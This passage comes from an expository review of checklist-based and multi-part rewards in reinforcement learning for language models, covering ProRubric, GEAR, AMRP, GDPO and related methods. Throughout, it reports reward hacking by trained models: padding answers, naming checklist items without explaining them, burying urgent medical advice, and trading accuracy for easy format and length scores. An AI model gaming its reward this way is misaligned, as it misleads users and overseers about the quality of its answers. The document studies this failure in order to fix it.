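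A fall in appropriateness can mean that the model left out the key decision or that it buried the decision in other material. In another example, the trained model did tell the user to call 911, but only after 2,165 characters. Strictly, sub-goal neglect means leaving the decision out, but a frightened parent may stop reading before reaching a buried one.

### Changing only the aggregation

The researchers' own method, ProRubric, is the grouped checklist described earlier, in which a group counts only if the answer meets all its criteria. One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts its 32 criteria, with a total weight of 233, into four groups: recognising the emergency (59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). Describing whiplash earned 7 points by itself when the weights of the met criteria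 were added up, but under ProRubric it earns nothing unless the answer also meets all the other criteria for possible causes.

ProRubric changes more than the aggregation, because it also rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a failure clause. To isolate the effect of grouping, the researchers also trained a model with the same groups in their original wording and told the judge that every item in a group must hold. The table shows both versions and the main alternatives, all with the 4-billion-parameter model.

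| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with graded credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
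| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and using a single overall rating recovered 38%. Both also improved coverage, so appropriateness didn't improve because the model learned less.

Halving the length limit cut the average answer from 11,700 to 6,800 characters but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters and scored much better, so length alone can't explain the fall. But even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this test doesn't show whether cutting them to that length would help more.

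The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness stayed at about 25. As the earlier worked examples showed, changing the weights in a sum can have no effect until the change is large enough. The researchers tried only one set of new weights, so a heavier weight on the critical criteria might still have worked.

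A strong penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness to 49.3 under the plain sum, but coverage rose only from 26.6 to 28.4, so the model had learned little.

### Why strictness may not be the cure

Graded credit, where the judge gave each group a score from 0 to 3 instead of a pass or a fail, did as well as strict grouping. Appropriateness was 36.3 with graded credit and 36.8 with strict grouping, a difference well within the variation between seeds. The overall rating isn't strict either, since a judge can forgive one missing item if the rest of the answer is good. The researchers therefore don't claim that strict conjunction is the better rule. The successful versions all avoid adding up separate scores for individual criteria.

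The number of groups made little difference to appropriateness. With a single group, about two thirds of the sets of eight answers received identical rewards, which gave GRPO no training signal. The model still scored 36.9 for appropriateness, although its coverage was lower.

Every version in the table stayed far below the untrained model's 54.1. One reason is that ProRubric still adds the groups' points together. In the car-accident example, an answer that fails to recognise the emergency but satisfies the other three groups earns 174 of 233 points, or 0.75. A model can therefore still make up for failing the most urgent group by satisfying the others, and it still earns reward for adding material. The untrained model leads on this measure, but its short, cautious answers miss most of the criteria in the full checklists.

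The best medical model overall was trained by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on example answers, each of which had the highest checklist score among six candidates. It reached 66.3 on appropriateness and matched ProRubric on coverage. Using a checklist to select good answers therefore doesn't have to cause the damage that training directly on the checklist score did. But imitation lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points.

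All the judges were models, and the size of the effect depends on which judge is used. The next table shows appropriateness as rated by three judges. One of them, Doubao-lite, belongs to the same model family as the judge that supplied the training rewards.

| Judge | Untrained | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used above | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 20.3 |
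| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 75.9 |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, but the fall is only 8 points with Doubao-lite as judge, compared with 28 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a separate set of physician-graded answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, out of a maximum of 1). Agreement was weakest on how complex a response should be, which matters for a study of overlong answers.

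Judge models that saw no checklist also usually chose the untrained model over the one trained on the sum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 66% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. When the untrained model was compared with ProRubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually chose ProRubric, but GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained model.

### Testing the incentive before training

A designer can check for this problem without training a model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a test that edits each of the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions in a specific way and records how the reward changes. If an edit makes the answer worse but raises the reward, training will probably teach the model to make that kind of edit. The table gives the average change in reward, out of a full reward of 100.

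| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric | One overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

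The paraphrase shows how much the reward can change when the content stays the same, so changes of about 1 point mean little. Under the weighted sum, naming an item without explaining it adds 7.3 points, and deleting the key advice subtracts 0.9. If these effects are additive, an answer that does both gains 6.4 points. As the earlier formula for marginal incentives predicts, grouping the criteria removes the gain from naming an item, because an isolated item rarely completes a group.

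However, none of the four rewards falls much when the key advice is deleted. The untrained model's answers already fail many groups, and an answer can't lose credit for a group it has already failed. This probably explains the small penalties under grouping, although the researchers didn't test it. The edit test therefore gives stronger evidence that grouping reduces the reward for padding than it does that grouping protects the most important item.

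### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers repeated the edit test in three other subjects. They also trained a model in each and scored its answers to 200 questions on four general criteria. An answer had to address the main request first, fit the user's situation, include only helpful material and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns give the change in this score from the untrained model.

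| Subject | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance | Change after training on the sum | Change after training on ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Naming items raises the reward most in medicine, where appropriateness also fell the most. In science, naming items doesn't raise the reward, because the criteria often require a derivation and a model can't satisfy them by mentioning a term. Appropriateness still fell by 11.2 points in science, which the researchers attribute to the reward for adding unrequested substance. Writing has nearly the same incentive to add substance as medicine, yet its score improved, and the researchers don't settle on a reason. The edit test can identify a risky reward,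 but with only four subjects it's hard to tell how well it predicts the damage.

In science, changing only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, so the wording of the criteria matters there too. Unlike the others, the science checklists average only 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, so the study can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the checklist.

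It isn't clear that the science answers got worse. In a comparison without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the answers of the model trained on the sum in 262 of 300 pairs, although almost all of those answers included unnecessary material, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of decided pairs. The new answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges weighed those qualities differently. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the research literature, the weighted sum scored slightly higher than ProRubric at both model sizes.

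### Four explanations and what they predict

Other researchers have found different faults in checklist rewards. Each explanation predicts that a different change should help.

| Suspected fault | What should help | What should help little |
|---|---|---|
| The reward adds up criteria that the judge scored separately | Judging criteria together without rewriting them | Shorter answers or modest changes in weight |
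| The checklist leaves out ways in which an answer can be bad | Adding the missing criteria, even to a sum | Regrouping the existing criteria |
| Criteria earn credit when something they depend on has failed | Reducing the credit of the dependent criteria | Reducing the credit of unrelated criteria |
| The judge's scores separate good from bad answers more sharply on some criteria | Limiting extreme scores | Giving every criterion the same official weight |

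The results so far support the first prediction in medicine and dialogue, but they don't rule out the others. The overall rating is an ambiguous case because it changes the aggregation and adds missing criteria at the same time. In the edit test, it fell by 4.5 points when an answer recommended a needless test, even though no criterion on the checklist forbade this, so the judge was evidently applying standards beyond the checklist.

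### Checklists without enough penalties

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the judge's errors from faults in the checklist. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using a weighted sum as the reward, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

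| Training judge | Wrong share of new credit, medicine | Wrong share of new credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A stronger judge reduces this kind of reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and hacking means that training increases the bias term. The ProRubric experiments used the same training judge for every medical reward, so they don't show how much of the fall in appropriateness a better judge would have prevented.

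Even with the strong judge, the finished medical model had become worse in other ways. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the three leading models the checklist, those models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the checklist, they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

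Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the problem lies in what the checklists contain. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. It's much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This evidence is correlational and comes from one training run per setting. They didn't test whether adding penalties would solve the problem.

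An experiment in the appendix of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes close to that test. The researchers added one criterion to every medical checklist. It required the model's response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With four groups, the new criterion carried a fifth of the total weight. The table reports appropriateness.

| Checklist | Weighted sum | ProRubric | One overall rating |
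|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.0 | 36.8 | 36.7 |
| With the extra criterion | 34.2 | 43.1 | 44.1 |

As the missing-criteria explanation predicts, adding this one criterion under the plain sum helped almost as much as grouping all the original criteria, which reached 34.9. Combining the extra criterion with ProRubric raised appropriateness by 17.1 points, nearly the sum of their separate gains (8.2 and 10.8). The two explanations therefore seem to involve largely separate faults, and a designer can correct both.

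The extra criterion may make the remedy look better than it is, because it checks for almost the same thing as the held-out measure. The researchers leave it out of ProRubric for this reason. The training judge also applied the criterion poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of cases in which the judge had failed the untrained model's answers on this criterion, and found 52% of those verdicts unjustified.

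Some ways of detecting reward hacking would miss a fault in the checklist. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) counts the criteria that the training judge accepts but a stronger judge rejects. This is a good check on the training judge, but if both judges use the same incomplete checklist, they can agree on every criterion while the answers get worse.

### When one criterion contains several requirements

Grouping has a weakness because judges sometimes give credit when an answer meets only some of a criterion's requirements. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrong credits and found that 36% were of this kind. In most of these, the answer needed to do two things and did one. The proportion was nearly the same for both judges, although the weak one gave about seven times as many wrong credits.

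A grouped checklist creates many more criteria of this kind. ProRubric's judge gives one verdict for a whole group, so a lenient judge can let the items an answer meets make up for the ones it misses, which grouping was meant to prevent. The same could happen with an instruction that has several constraints. If a user asks for three bullet points in French that don't name a drug, and the trainer turns this into one criterion, the judge may accept three French bullet points that name the drug. It's probably safer to have the judge check each constraint separately and let a program combine the verdicts, although the judge then no longer assesses the answer as a whole, which seems to have helped in medicine.

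### Credit that depends on another criterion

Some criteria are worth meeting only if another one holds. Citing evidence well is of little use in an answer with the wrong facts, but a weighted sum rewards it anyway. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a method called GEAR that reduces such credit. It marks in advance which criteria on a checklist depend on which others. During training, it then multiplies each criterion's score by a factor for every criterion it depends on:

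factor = q + (1 − q) × λ

Here q is the score of the criterion it depends on, after any reductions of its own, and λ is the share of the credit that remains if that criterion fails completely. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for its use of evidence but only 0.1 for factual accuracy. If factual accuracy is a strong prerequisite, the factor is 0.1 + (1 − 0.1) × 0.2 = 0.28, and the evidence score falls to 0.9 × 0.28, or about 0.25.

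They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on medical, writing and legal questions. The scores below are averages over both models and all three benchmarks.

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.5 |
| Weighted sum, with dependencies written into the criteria | 70.2 |
| GEAR | 73.3 |

Writing the dependencies into the criteria produced more than half of the improvement, with the scores still summed. For example, a designer could tell the judge to give credit for evidence only if the facts are correct. The result supports the view that wording and aggregation both matter. A stricter version of GEAR, which removed all credit when a prerequisite failed, did worse than the plain sum.

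On the medical benchmark, GEAR scored 62.9, the plain sum 56.7 and a version with randomly chosen dependencies 55.8. Reducing credit therefore helped only when the dependencies made sense. In ProRubric's experiments, by contrast, putting every criterion into a single group did as well on appropriateness as sorting them carefully. The studies may not conflict, because Lv and colleagues measured performance with checklist scores, which are closer to coverage than to appropriateness and so can't show whether GEAR prevents answers from becoming bloated. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 73% of decided cases, but they weren't judging as medical or legal experts.

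GEAR also can't add criteria missing from the checklist. If two criteria don't depend on each other, such as an emergency referral and a reminder to drink water, GEAR doesn't change how the reward trades one off against the other.

### Equal weights with unequal influence

A judge can also give a continuous score that expresses its confidence, such as its log-probability of answering "yes" minus its log-probability of answering "no". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* studies what happens when a trainer averages these scores. The *reward gain* of a criterion is the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. A criterion's influence on the reward is its weight times its gain, so criteria with equal weights can have very different effects.

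In this example, the first answer meets criteria B and C, and the second meets only A. The judge is much more emphatic about A than about B or C.

| Answer | A | B | C | Average | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −5 | 8 | 8 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Second | 25 | −2 | −2 | 7.0 | 1.3 |

The gain is 30 for A and 10 for each of the others. The second answer has the higher average although it meets fewer criteria. Trying to correct this by giving every criterion the same gain made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the original scores ranked every answer to a question correctly in 75.3% of cases, and the equalised scores did so in 70.3%, even though the researchers used the correct labels to calculate the gains. This is partly because stretching the scores of a criterion with a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors on it.

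The paper's alternative, *dual-center clipping*, limits extreme scores. It sorts all the scores for a question and splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that leaves the scores closest to their cluster's median. It then moves every score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer median. In the example, the clusters are (−5, −2, −2) and (8, 8, 25), so the range runs from −2 to 8. The 25 becomes 8, the −5 becomes −2, and the first answer moves ahead.

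Clipping raised the share of perfect rankings to 77.2%. The researchers also trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing tasks, using a stronger judge and three seeds. The untrained model scored 43.3 on WritingBench. Training on the original scores raised this to 45.8, while training on clipped scores raised it to 52.2. The gap between the two trained models is large compared with the variation between seeds, so extreme scores seem to have held back training here.

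This explanation probably accounts for little of the damage in the medical studies, because the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts and scores of 0 and 1 have no extremes to clip. A criterion would still have less influence if the judge made more mistakes on it than on the others. The ranking tests also define the better answer as the one that meets more criteria, so they treat all criteria as equally important. If A in the example were the emergency referral, clipping would move the answer without the referral into first place.

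## Why do easy sub-scores crowd out hard ones during training?

In many of the earlier examples, the agent neglected a part because neglecting it earned more reward. An agent can also neglect a part even when a complete attempt would earn the most. Training reinforces only what the agent already does, and the agent may stop making useful attempts at the hard part before it has learned from them.

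Suppose a language model is trained on math problems and gets one point for a correct answer and one for the required format. Early in training, half its rollouts have the right format and one in twenty is correct. If these successes are independent, 99% of groups of eight contain rollouts both with and without the right format, so the model learns about formatting from nearly every group. Only 34% of groups contain a correct answer, and in the rest the format reward alone determines what training reinforces.

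The model therefore moves towards whatever kind of answer gets the format right most reliably. If that is a short answer with little working, correct answers become rarer and even fewer groups contain one. Even when a group does contain a correct answer, GRPO makes no update if that answer is badly formatted and the other seven are wrong but well formatted, because all eight earn one point. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* calls such ties *profile aliasing* and the way a model then gets stuck on the easy rewards *shortcut lock-in*.

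### A model that learned to answer briefly and wrongly

The main evidence is the training run described at the start, which weighted accuracy, format and length equally. Between steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, while format and length together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. If every problem were equally hard, the share of groups with no correct answer would have risen from 9% to 47% over the same steps.

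The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 problems using GRPO with a group size of eight. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000, the maximum response length. They compared equal weights with several alternatives, including their own method, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), and two versions of an earlier method called DRBO. The table gives average scores on three sets of competition problems, MATH-500, AMC and AIME.

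| Weights during training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed, accuracy counts double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| DRBO, more weight on low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| DRBO, more weight on improving scores | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

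The last column is proportional to the equally weighted reward, and it shows that training with equal weights did not find the best available policy for that reward. Doubling the weight on accuracy raised all three scores, as did both versions of DRBO, so training could reach policies with a higher equally weighted reward. This is better evidence of lock-in than AMRP's result, because AMRP changed the priorities among the sub-scores as well as the path of training, and its policy earns less than the equal-weights policy under the original reward.

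The token limit explains much of AMRP's loss in length and format scores. Harder problems need longer solutions, and a response that reaches 3,000 tokens loses its length score and usually its format score, because it never closes its answer block. With a higher limit, the three rewards might hardly have competed. They competed less on a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, where equal weights raised accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9% and AMRP raised it to 18.6% with almost the same format and length scores.

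### Moving weight to the lagging score

AMRP recalculates the weights during training, like the adaptive weights discussed earlier, but uses three signals. For component i, μ_i is a running average of its score, σ_i is a running standard deviation, and Δ_i is the latest change in μ_i. Let m be the average of all the μ_i. With the default settings for mathematics, and leaving out a tiny constant, the rule is

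S_i = softplus(5 × (m − μ_i))

V_i = 1 + σ_i/μ_i

P_i = softplus(−5 × Δ_i)

w_i = K × S_i V_i P_i / Σ_j S_j V_j P_j

where K is the number of components and softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that stays positive and grows with x. A component gains weight if its score lags behind the others (S), varies a lot relative to its average (V), or has stopped improving (P). The weights always average 1.

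Suppose three sub-scores are each graded pass or fail. Accuracy averages 0.10, format and length each average 0.95, and none of these averages is changing. The rule then gives accuracy a weight of 2.87 and the other two 0.07 each. Accuracy counts about 43 times as much as format, so it's not surprising that the model sacrificed some formatting. If accuracy caught up, all three weights would return to 1.

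The default settings gave the highest average accuracy of those tested. Other settings gave between 54.5% and 59.1%, far above the 37.5% from equal weights but not all above the untrained model's 55.9%. AMRP clearly prevented the drop in accuracy seen with equal weights in these runs, but the evidence that it made the model better at mathematics is weaker.

The main results also come from single runs, and one ablation suggests that results vary a lot between runs. Removing P lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 57.1%, even though P can hardly affect the weights. Because the averages are smoothed, even a batch that scores 0.3 above the running average lowers P only from 0.69 to 0.62.

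Equal weights also did harm when a model had to answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long answers, Qwen3-4B's citation score rose from 39.0 to 44.6 while correctness fell from 22.2 to 18.0. In one example, the retrieved text contained the answer, "Rob Davies", but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of a government department without naming him. AMRP raised both scores, to 59.5 for citations and 23.5 for correctness. Reweighting helps little when scores tend to rise together, as helpfulness, correctness and coherence do in open-ended conversation, where AMRP averaged 79.5 and equal weights 78.9.

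### A score's spread acts as a hidden weight

A component affects a group-relative advantage only through differences between rollouts. If every rollout earns 0.9 for style, the style reward adds nothing to any advantage, however large its weight. When components vary independently, each one's share of the variation in the summed reward is

w_i²σ_i² / Σ_j w_j²σ_j²

where σ_i is now the component's standard deviation within the group. In the opening example, with format right half the time and answers correct 5% of the time, the variances are 0.25 and 0.0475. Format therefore accounts for 84% of the variation, although both rewards have the same official weight.

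Once 99% of rollouts have the right format, the variance of the format score falls to 0.0099, and accuracy accounts for 83% of the variation in the total reward. Lock-in is therefore not inevitable, because training shifts toward accuracy when the easy score levels off, provided the model still produces enough correct answers to learn from.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising each reward separately. The method subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by that reward's standard deviation before adding the results. It then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

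The simplest case has two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. The table leaves out the final rescaling and uses the sample standard deviation, as in the paper.

| Rewards of first rollout | Rewards of second rollout | Advantages from the sum | Advantages from separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

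The summed rewards are (0, 1) in the first row and (0, 2) in the second. GRPO divides each pair by its own spread, so both rows get the same advantages, and a response that meets two requirements gets no larger an advantage than a response that meets one. Normalising each sub-score separately makes the advantage in the second row twice as large.

The third row is still a tie. In a group of three where two rollouts meet only the first requirement and one meets only the second, separate normalisation gives non-zero advantages for each requirement, but with equal weights they cancel exactly when added. The earlier group of seven well-formatted wrong answers and one badly formatted correct answer stays tied for the same reason. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that separate normalisation resolves such ties in the group of three.

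Separate normalisation helps the hard part when its successes are rarer than those on the easy part and don't simply mirror them. In the group below, four of the eight rollouts are well formatted, and one of the other four is correct. The calculations divide by the number of rollouts, as in the first section.

| Rollout | Number in the group | Advantage from the sum | Advantage from separate normalisation |
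|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, badly formatted | 1 | +0.77 | +1.65 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 4 | +0.77 | +0.62 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 3 | −1.29 | −1.38 |

Within each group, the method still computes a weighted sum, but it divides each weight w_i by σ_i, so a rare success counts more than a common one. Because the parts are still added together, a high score on one can offset a low score on another. A group with no correct answers still provides no training signal for correctness.

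### How much separate normalisation helped

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with separate normalisation, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. The gains were smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model.

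They also tried leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which is enough to give (0, 1) and (0, 2) different advantages. Accuracy was 29.3%, but the model scored 0% on format, so more distinct advantages evidently don't guarantee better training.

In the mathematics experiments, models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. The models could write up to 32,000 tokens during testing.

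| Model | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, separate | Too long, GRPO | Too long, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Separate normalisation lost less accuracy than GRPO, but the model still learned the easy reward first. With both methods, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Correctness recovered further with separate normalisation and kept rising, whereas with GRPO it began to decline after about 400 steps. For the two larger models, the AIME gains of 2.9 and 2.3 points are each less than one problem out of 30, and on four other benchmarks the two methods scored within a point of each other.

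Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the 7-billion-parameter model's share of overlong AIME answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points under either method. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. One likely reason is that even a modest length reward keeps pushing the model towards short answers until nearly all fit the limit, so a smaller weight mostly delays the result.

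Giving the length reward only for correct answers improved accuracy. This condition removes the shortcut, since a short wrong answer then gets no reward. With separate normalisation, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of answers were overlong.

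On programming problems with three rewards, for tests passed, answer length and avoiding crashes, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests. Normalising each reward separately led to fewer overlong answers and fewer crashes on all four test sets.

### Later tests

In the AMRP experiments, separate normalisation with equal weights reached an average accuracy of 52.5%, compared with 37.5% for GRPO and 55.9% for the untrained model, so it avoided most of the loss seen with GRPO. PPO, which uses a learned critic, reached 54.3% with the same weights. However, its length score was almost the same as the untrained model's, so it may have kept its accuracy partly by learning less of the easy behaviour. Adding AMRP raised accuracy to 57.2% with separate normalisation and 57.8% with PPO.

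A larger difference appeared in image captioning, where the rewards were continuous scores instead of pass or fail. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on three rewards: whether the caption's claims were correct, how much of a reference caption it covered, and how well it read. In the table, DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how useful the caption is for answering questions, and CapArena compares whole captions by preference.

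| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| GRPO on the summed rewards | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |
| Separate normalisation | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |

GRPO made the model worse on all three measures, while normalising each reward separately improved them all. Both runs used the same equally weighted rewards, so the normalisation method probably caused much of the gap, although the paper's comparison has no error ranges.

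Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained a model without known answers. One reward was the share of rollouts that gave the same final answer, and the other measured the model's confidence in each token. The two rewards have different numerical scales, and when the researchers added them before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the update by roughly a factor of ten. Normalising them separately fixed the imbalance, but training still degenerated around step 240. Neither reward checks whether an answer is right. The researchers delayed the collapse by penalising large changes to the 2% of tokens that contributed most to the model's growing certainty, while training on the other tokens as usual.

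Verma tried a similar idea without success. His search agent had five reward components, for correct answers, use of retrieved text, low cost, avoiding repeated searches and valid tool calls. He tested four variants that normalised each component separately, and none beat his earlier setup, which combined the components into one score gated on correctness. He also calls his method GDPO, but it's his own. One variant crashed and another ran out of memory, so the comparison wasn't clean. Verma attributes the results to correlations between the components. An agent that searches thoroughly uses more retrieved text but also costs more, so the separate advantages partly cancel.

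### When tiny differences count too much

Dividing by a small standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose four rollouts have accuracy scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a judge gives them style scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.91. If the scores are added before normalising, the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. If each score is normalised separately, the correct answers get +1 for accuracy and −1 for style, while the wrong ones get −1 for accuracy and +1 for style. Each total is zero, so a style difference of 0.01 cancels the entire advantage for being correct.

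The method treats noise in the judge's scores the same way as a small but meaningful difference. The same arithmetic affects pass-or-fail rewards when nearly every rollout passes. If 15 of 16 rollouts are well formatted, the one that isn't gets a format advantage of −3.87, which could outweigh the advantage it earns for a correct answer. A designer could set a minimum for the standard deviation. With a minimum of 0.1, the style scores in the example would contribute only ±0.05. The constants that some implementations add to avoid dividing by zero are too small to have this effect.

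The captioning results show that the risk doesn't always outweigh the benefit when scores are continuous. The risk probably matters most when a designer adds many minor components. Five separately normalised components with equal weights have equal influence in any group where all five vary, even if four of them barely vary. Verma noted that the signal for correct answers became diluted in two of his failed variants, which fits this explanation, although he didn't test it.

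### Separate credit for each subtask

All these methods apply a single advantage to every token in a rollout. An agent that gathers the right materials for an experiment but misreads the result therefore gets the same feedback for both. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward by subtask and directs each subtask's advantage to the turns where that subtask mattered.

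The designer lists the subtasks in advance. After each rollout, the model grades its own work on every subtask from 1 to 5 and names the turn that decided the outcome. If rollout i earned a total reward R_i and has grade g_ik on subtask k, that subtask's share of the reward is

r_ik = R_i × (g_ik − 1) / Σ_j (g_ij − 1)

Its advantage is this share minus the group's average share for the same subtask. Here are two rollouts that each earned 0.4.

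| Rollout | Grades for gathering and interpreting | Shares | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 | 0.1, 0.3 | −0.1, +0.1 |
| B | 4, 2 | 0.3, 0.1 | +0.1, −0.1 |

GRPO would give both rollouts an advantage of zero. The new method concentrates each subtask's advantage around its decisive turn, following a bell curve. Training then reinforces B's gathering and A's interpreting, and discourages A's gathering and B's interpreting.

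The shares always add up to the reward from the environment, so the model can't raise its total by grading itself generously. If every rollout in a group earned 0, every share is also 0, and the method can't extract a learning signal from that group. If the designer weights all subtasks equally, the advantages add up to the ordinary GRPO deviation, apart from a constant factor, so any benefit comes from assigning credit to the right turns.

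Terzolo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks. The method scored 11.5 points higher than GRPO on ScienceWorld (95% interval 9.8 to 13.3) and 9.8 points higher on FrozenLake (7.0 to 12.8), where an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. On a question-answering task and a research task, any gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The subtasks in those two tasks tended to go well or badly together, which left little for the method to separate.

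The intervals cover only the choice of test problems, not variation between training runs. The full recipe also lets the model reflect on failed rollouts, retry them and learn from successful retries, so the gains over GRPO don't isolate the effect of the decomposition. Terzolo and colleagues needed several attempts per task to settle on subtasks, and they recommend defining them as stages in time, such as planning a search and then extracting evidence. When the subtasks were broad skills such as "reasoning" and "tool use", the grader tended to name the same turn for all of them, so credit was no longer separated by subtask.

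### Catching neglect in the training log

In the equal-weights mathematics run, total reward rose between steps 35 and 40 while accuracy fell. Recording each component separately, rather than only the total, would have shown the drop. Verma's five-part reward had the same problem over a longer period. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of held-out questions answered exactly right fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%.

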